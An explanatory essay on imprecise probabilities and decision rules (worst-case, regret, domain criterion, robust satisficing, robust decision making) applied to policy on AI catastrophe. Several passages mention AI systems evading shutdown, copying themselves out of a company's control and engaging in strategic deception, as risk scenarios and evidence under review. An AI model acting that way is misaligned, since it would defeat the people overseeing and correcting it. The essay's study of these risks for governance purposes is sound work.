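An imprecise probability represents a person's belief with a set of credences instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has precise, coherent credences, and the committee represents one person's opinions. The person is sure of whatever all the members agree on. For example, the members may give extinction by 2100 probabilities from 0.1% to 20% but all agree that it is at least as likely as extinction by 2050.

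The values in the ranges in Bates's essay on AI risk could be averaged because each had its own probability, but the committee's members have no weights and so have no average.

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known argument for imprecision. He imagined an urn of 90 marbles, 30 of them red and the other 60 blue or yellow in an unknown mixture.

| Bet pays if the marble is | Chance of winning |
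|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they had precise credences and wanted the highest expected winnings, the first choice would mean they thought red more likely than blue, and the second would mean the opposite, since yellow wins either bet in that choice. No precise credence fits both choices, but they make sense for someone who gives blue a probability range of 0 to 2/3 and prefers bets with known chances.

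Another possible explanation is that people suspect whoever offers the bet has rigged the mixture, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions experiments in which the pattern was rarer than researchers usually assume. Ellsberg's choices also show only what people do, not what they should do. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote in *Tough enough?* (2020), argues that imprecision is often the right response, because opinions should be as incomplete or conflicted as the evidence behind them. On this view, someone who gives AI catastrophe a probability of exactly 10%, and rejects 9% and 11%, claims to know more than the evidence supports.

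### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has precise credences. He imagines offering someone two bets on the same claim, one right after the other.

| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so a person who knows that both are coming would be foolish to refuse both. Nobody with a precise credence would refuse both, because A is worth taking if the credence is below 60% and B is worth taking if it is above 40%. But suppose the person's credence ranges from 10% to 80%. At 80%, A has an expected loss of $5, and at 10%, B has an expected loss of $7.50. Someone who refuses any bet that has an expected loss at some credence in their range will refuse both.

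One answer is that the person should take A and then B, because the pair is safe. Elga objects that having already taken A should not make B more attractive to someone who values every dollar equally. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that his assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend one rule against Elga, which is to choose the option with the highest minimum expected value.

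B looks less strange if we think of it as insurance. A fire policy protects someone who owns the house but is only a gamble for anyone else. Similarly, B protects someone who holds A against having misjudged the probability. This seems a good reply to Elga, but it requires a person with imprecise credences to judge decisions together. A government that assessed each AI policy separately could reject two measures that would have been safe as a pair.

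### Where the range should end

Someone also has to decide whose probabilities to include in the range. If it includes every published figure, it runs from Thorstad's 0.00002% to Yampolskiy's 99.99% and rules out almost nothing. Leaving out either figure requires judging it unreasonable.

New evidence may not narrow the range much. Suppose the range is 0.1% to 20%, and an experiment gives a result that is four times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If every probability assignment in the range treats the evidence as that strong, all the odds are multiplied by four, and the range becomes 0.4% to 50%. The odds at the top are still about 250 times those at the bottom. That ratio shrinks only if the assignments differ on how strong the evidence is, or if the person drops assignments whose predictions have failed.

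The ends of the range may also be blurred. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, treats imprecise credences as a kind of vagueness and argues that this avoids Elga's objection. Just as no exact height separates tall people from the rest, no exact figure would separate reasonable credences from unreasonable ones. This is probably closer than a sharply bounded range to how people think about AI risk. A calculation still needs definite ends, so an official should try several ranges and see whether the recommendation changes.

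### The worst case and the greatest regret

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units. A moderate policy costs 5 units and removes 30% of the risk, and a strict one costs 60 and removes 70%. Each expected loss in the table is the cost of the policy plus the expected loss from the remaining risk.

| | p = 0.1% | p = 5% | p = 20% | Worst expected loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
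| Do nothing | 1 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 80 |
| Moderate policy | 5.7 | 40 | 145 | 145 | 25 |
| Strict policy | 60.3 | 75 | 120 | 120 | 59.3 |

Under the worst-case rule, the official chooses the policy with the smallest maximum expected loss, which is the strict one. Under the regret rule, the official compares each policy with the best one available at the same probability. At 20%, the strict policy is best and the moderate one is 25 units worse, so its regret is 25. At 0.1%, doing nothing is best and the strict policy's regret is 59.3. The official then chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is the moderate one.

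Both rules use only the ends of the range, not the 5% in the middle. In the next table, the bottom stays at 0.1% and the top varies.

| Top of the range | Worst-case rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 3% | Moderate | Do nothing |
| 10% | Moderate | Moderate |
| 20% | Strict | Moderate |
| 30% | Strict | Strict |

Under the worst-case rule, a single alarmed adviser can decide the policy by raising the top of the range, while a sceptic who lowers the bottom has no effect. Mogensen and Thorstad object that such rules give the most extreme members of the committee too much power. A policy that did much better at moderate probabilities could lose to one that did slightly better at the extremes.

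The worst-case rule does not automatically favour restrictions on AI either. Suppose the strict policy might cause a loss of 150 instead of 60, because it could delay medical advances. Its worst expected loss becomes 210, and the moderate policy is now the better choice under the rule. An official who considers the worst AI might do, but not the worst a policy might do, has biased the comparison.

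The regret rule has a different problem, which is that adding an option it rejects can change its recommendation. Suppose someone proposes a complete ban that costs 80 and removes all the risk. If the probability of catastrophe is 20%, the ban beats every other policy, which raises the moderate policy's greatest regret from 25 to 65. The strict policy's greatest regret stays at 59.3, and the ban's is 79. The rule now recommends the strict policy, although the official has learned nothing new about the original three options.

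Lempert and his colleagues at RAND favor regret as a measure because it helps officials avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad care more about keeping the choice stable when someone adds an option. They also point out that regret can be zero even in a catastrophe. If runaway warming were about to make the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could stop it, every policy would do equally badly, so none would cause any regret.

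### Good enough across most of the range

Another approach is the domain criterion, which the management scientist Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. The official chooses the policy that is best over the largest part of the probability range. If p could be anywhere between 0.1% and 20%, doing nothing is best up to about 1.7% (8% of the range), the moderate policy is best from there to 13.75% (61%), and the strict policy is best above that (31%). The official would therefore choose the moderate policy.

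Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which each probability counts as a vote for the policy that is best at that probability. The comparison exposes a flaw, which is that splitting a policy in two can change the winner. If the official splits the moderate policy into two nearly identical versions, each best on half of the range where the original was best, each version gets about 30% of the vote and the strict policy wins with 31%.

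Robust satisficing avoids this by counting every good enough policy as acceptable at each probability. The official sets a limit on expected loss and picks the policy that stays within it over as much of the range of probabilities as possible.

| Highest acceptable expected loss | Do nothing | Moderate | Strict | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Up to 5% | Up to 6.4% | Never | Moderate |
| 100 | Up to 10% | Up to 13.6% | Up to 13.3% | Moderate |
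| 120 | Up to 12% | Up to 16.4% | Up to 20% | Strict |

The choice depends on the limit. Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed limit for catastrophic risks, because a catastrophe is bad by an absolute standard. If the limit depended on regret, adding an option could again change the result. Under a "good enough" rule, the official might also choose a policy that is worse than another at every probability, so the official should first remove any such policies. Mogensen and Thorstad find robust satisficing promising but not proven. Nobody yet has a record of long-term decisions that would show whether it works, and other voting methods need no limit.

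### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues developed a practical method for using ideas like these, called robust decision making, at RAND around the year 2000. It usually goes as follows:

1. Officials and analysts list their goals, the available policies and the things they do not know, and build a computer model that connects them.
2. They run every policy through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, each with different values for the unknowns.
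3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate a policy's failures from its successes.
4. They compare what each policy gains and gives up, and revise the policies to deal with the failures.
5. They choose signposts, which are observable events that will tell them to change course, and decide in advance what they will do when one appears.
6. They run the revised policies again and look for futures that still defeat them.

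In an early study that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, David Robalino and Robert Lempert asked whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon. Their model simulated people and firms deciding which energy technologies to adopt. There were too many possible combinations of unknowns to run, so a search program selected 1,611 to represent them. The researchers then concentrated on the five unknowns that mattered most. Taxes with subsidies could work better than taxes alone if people's preferences varied and either the technologies became much cheaper at scale or people could learn about them by adopting them. A government could therefore look for signs of those conditions instead of forecasting the whole economy.

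The earlier example shows the value of signposts. Suppose the official starts with the moderate policy and will switch to the strict one if tests find AI systems evading shutdown. Suppose also that this warning appears only where the risk is 20%, and that the late switch brings the total cost to 60 and removes 65% of the risk. The expected losses are then 5.7, 40 and 130, and the greatest regret falls from 25 to 10. But if the warning never comes, the loss at 20% is still 145. Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would come first and whether people would act on it, so an official cannot assume that signposts will work.

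In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) presents methods of this kind as a way to repair conversations between experts, decision-makers and the public. This could be useful with AI, because two people may agree to start with a moderate policy and watch for the same warning sign even if one puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 20%.

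### Attempts to use it for AI

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies robust decision making to the safety policies of AI companies. These policies set out when a company must add safeguards or hold back a model, but contain little about how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself. Companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. The plans would then be checked for gaps and conflicts between them.

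Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that regulators need to act early and revise their rules as AI changes. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which does the most good when done before anyone has full information. They also find that major AI rules allow for revision but do not specify what evidence should prompt it. For example, it is unclear what evidence would lead the European Union to change its list of high-risk uses. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, because nobody can write a rule for every contingency. But unless officials agree in advance on what evidence should prompt a revision, they may argue about whether to act until it is too late.

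Both papers offer proposals, and published runs of the full method on policies against AI catastrophe are hard to find. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes software that would generate thousands of scenarios for AI governance groups. Some related work includes tests of other things. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) develops a way to find weak points in universities' AI rules by examining their documents. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) simulates organisations that decide how much authority to give an AI system. Its adaptive rule withdrew authority when the system's behaviour deteriorated and restored it as the evidence improved. That is encouraging for signposts, but the researchers chose how the simulated system could go wrong, and the rule relies on precise probabilities.

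The method may also be harder to use for AI than for climate policy. Robalino and Lempert could take some inputs from measurements, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation. A model of AI takeover would have few measured inputs, so running it 10,000 times would mainly show what follows from its builders' assumptions.

### Confidence alongside probability

Climate scientists report how good their evidence is separately from how likely an outcome is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Its likelihood terms each stand for a range of probabilities. "Likely", for example, means at least 66%. A report on AI could similarly give a 10% chance of catastrophe with very low confidence,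 to warn readers that the figure might soon change a lot.

The decision theorist Brian Hill suggests acting on such grades by demanding more confidence when more is at stake. Suppose an official has low confidence that the risk is between 2% and 10%, but high confidence that it is in the wider range of 0.1% to 20%. The official can use the narrow range for a minor, reversible decision but should use the wide one for a major decision. In the earlier example, the worst-case rule recommends the moderate policy for the narrow range and the strict policy for the wide one. Under Hill's approach, the same person can reasonably use different ranges for different decisions, but they still have to decide how much confidence each decision requires.

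Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) similarly grade evidence about AI in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the right thing, covered enough of it and would apply outside the laboratory. The overall grade was "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence rather than a probability.

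Deception was also weakly plausible. The evidence on self-copying was only "speculative", because the two available studies pointed in opposite directions. None of the 19 studies scored well on whether its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. They covered systems released up to mid-2025, before the break-in at Hugging Face. They recommend investing in better tests rather than dismissing the danger or raising an alarm.

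A danger could be large even if the evidence for it has a low grade. Realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities might be too risky to run, so the evidence could stay weak and a regulator who waited for a high grade might never act.

### Not knowing which way a policy points

A range can also include both benefit and harm. Philosophers call a severe form of this problem cluelessness. James Lenman argued in 2000 that the long-run effects of an action may be far larger than those anyone can foresee. Hilary Greaves later argued that good and bad possibilities seem to cancel out when there is no reason to expect one more than the other, as when helping someone cross the road might either prevent or cause some distant disaster. They do not cancel so easily when there are good arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them.

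Restrictions on AI may be such a case, because they might buy time for safety work or hand the lead to careless developers. Suppose the risk is known to be 10%, the loss would be 1,000, and a restriction costing 5 could cut the risk by as much as 30% or raise it by as much as 10%. Its net value then ranges from a gain of 25 to a loss of 15. Lowering the cost to 4 shifts the range to between a gain of 26 and a loss of 14, which leaves the official just as undecided. An official who was indifferent between restricting and not restricting would accept the restriction at the lower cost.

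The argument from unawareness has a stronger conclusion, that concern for everyone's welfare, present and future, gives no reason to prefer any action to any other. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Elga's paper, rejects this argument because it relies on imprecise probabilities. The official would always get an answer with a precise credence about the restriction's effects. But an answer that depends on the exact figure is not worth much if the evidence does not support that figure over others.

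Doing nothing also has unknown long-run effects, so cluelessness alone is not a reason to do nothing. A decision-maker can still decide on other grounds, such as duties to people alive now, or fund research into whether the long-run effects are good or bad. Cluelessness also gives an official a reason to prefer measures whose harmful side effects are easier to limit, such as incident reporting, over measures that could greatly change who leads in AI.

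### Outcomes nobody has imagined

All these methods can miss outcomes that nobody has thought of. A person can include such outcomes in an overall p(doom), which covers every route to an AI catastrophe. Accounting for them is harder when judging a policy, because nobody can say how much the policy would reduce an unknown danger.

In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who look only at the past commit what the paper calls the Lucretius problem and underestimate new dangers. Carpenter and colleagues want to move events from the unimagined group into the imagined one, in three stages that repeat:

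1. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes, including what causes them and what might limit the damage.
2. Insurance underwriters, who estimate risks for a living, give each story a probability and a range of losses.
3. Decision-makers combine these into an overall estimate.

American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta that scattered radioactive caesium. It specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. An insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers in that area, which it could not do if it were asked only about "a terrorist attack".

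In the simplest version of the model, the expected loss over a period is the expected number of events multiplied by the average loss from each. Suppose past records show one AI accident a century, with a loss of 50 units, or 0.5 a year. The writers then describe a new kind of failure, and the underwriters estimate that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause a loss of 1,000 units. That adds 1 unit a year and triples the expected loss to 1.5. The process can also reassure people if a frightening story turns out to require several unlikely events.

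Carpenter and colleagues want the two teams to stay independent. This seems wise, because someone who has spent weeks describing a disaster vividly is likely to overestimate its probability, as in the Linda experiments. They also recommend "thick" stories, which give underwriters more to examine. But each added detail makes a story less probable, so the underwriters should price the general type of failure as well as the specific version described.

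A mathematical model provides most of the support for the method, and according to the paper, some ambiguity will remain. Underwriters are used to pricing events they have at least some data on, but they would have very little on an AI takeover. Events nobody has imagined still count as zero unless somebody adds an allowance for them, and the size of that allowance is another guess.

### Whether the rules avoid personal probabilities

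Dark speculation uses personal probabilities openly. The other methods are supposed to need fewer of them, but often depend on them indirectly. In the worked example, every policy's expected loss rises with p, so the worst-case rule picks the same policy as someone certain that p is 20% would. The Hurwicz rule, a compromise, takes a weighted average of each policy's best and worst results. In this example, it picks the strict policy once the worst result has more than about 69% of the weight, which is equivalent to acting on a precise probability above 13.75%.

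Counting how much of the range favours a policy requires a similar choice. The moderate policy was best on 61% of the range when every percentage point counted equally. If the stretch from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as that from 1% to 10%, doing nothing is best on 53% of the range and the moderate policy on only 40%, so the domain criterion selects doing nothing. Choosing between these ways of counting looks very much like assigning probabilities to probabilities.

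Mogensen and Thorstad consider a reply. If an imprecise credence is itself the right response to the evidence, no member of the committee has the correct figure, so giving the members equal votes does not treat them as equally likely to be correct. They are not sure that this will persuade people, partly because supporters of robust methods often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct figure exists. The reply also fails when analysts count futures instead of credences, because exactly one future will happen. Suppose they generate 900 futures in which AI is easy to control and 100 in which it is hard. A policy that works when control is easy and fails when it is hard will pass in 90% of them, but reporting this as 90% robustness treats every future as equally likely.

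Robust decision making can reduce this problem by reporting the conditions under which a policy fails instead of a percentage of successes. Its users still have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and leaving out a future has the same effect on the decision as giving it a probability of zero.

The rules can still make a decision easier to defend, because they may require only a rough judgement. The moderate policy has the lowest expected loss of the three original options whenever p is between about 1.7% and 13.75%. An official who chooses it only has to persuade the public that p probably lies in that range, not that 5% is correct.
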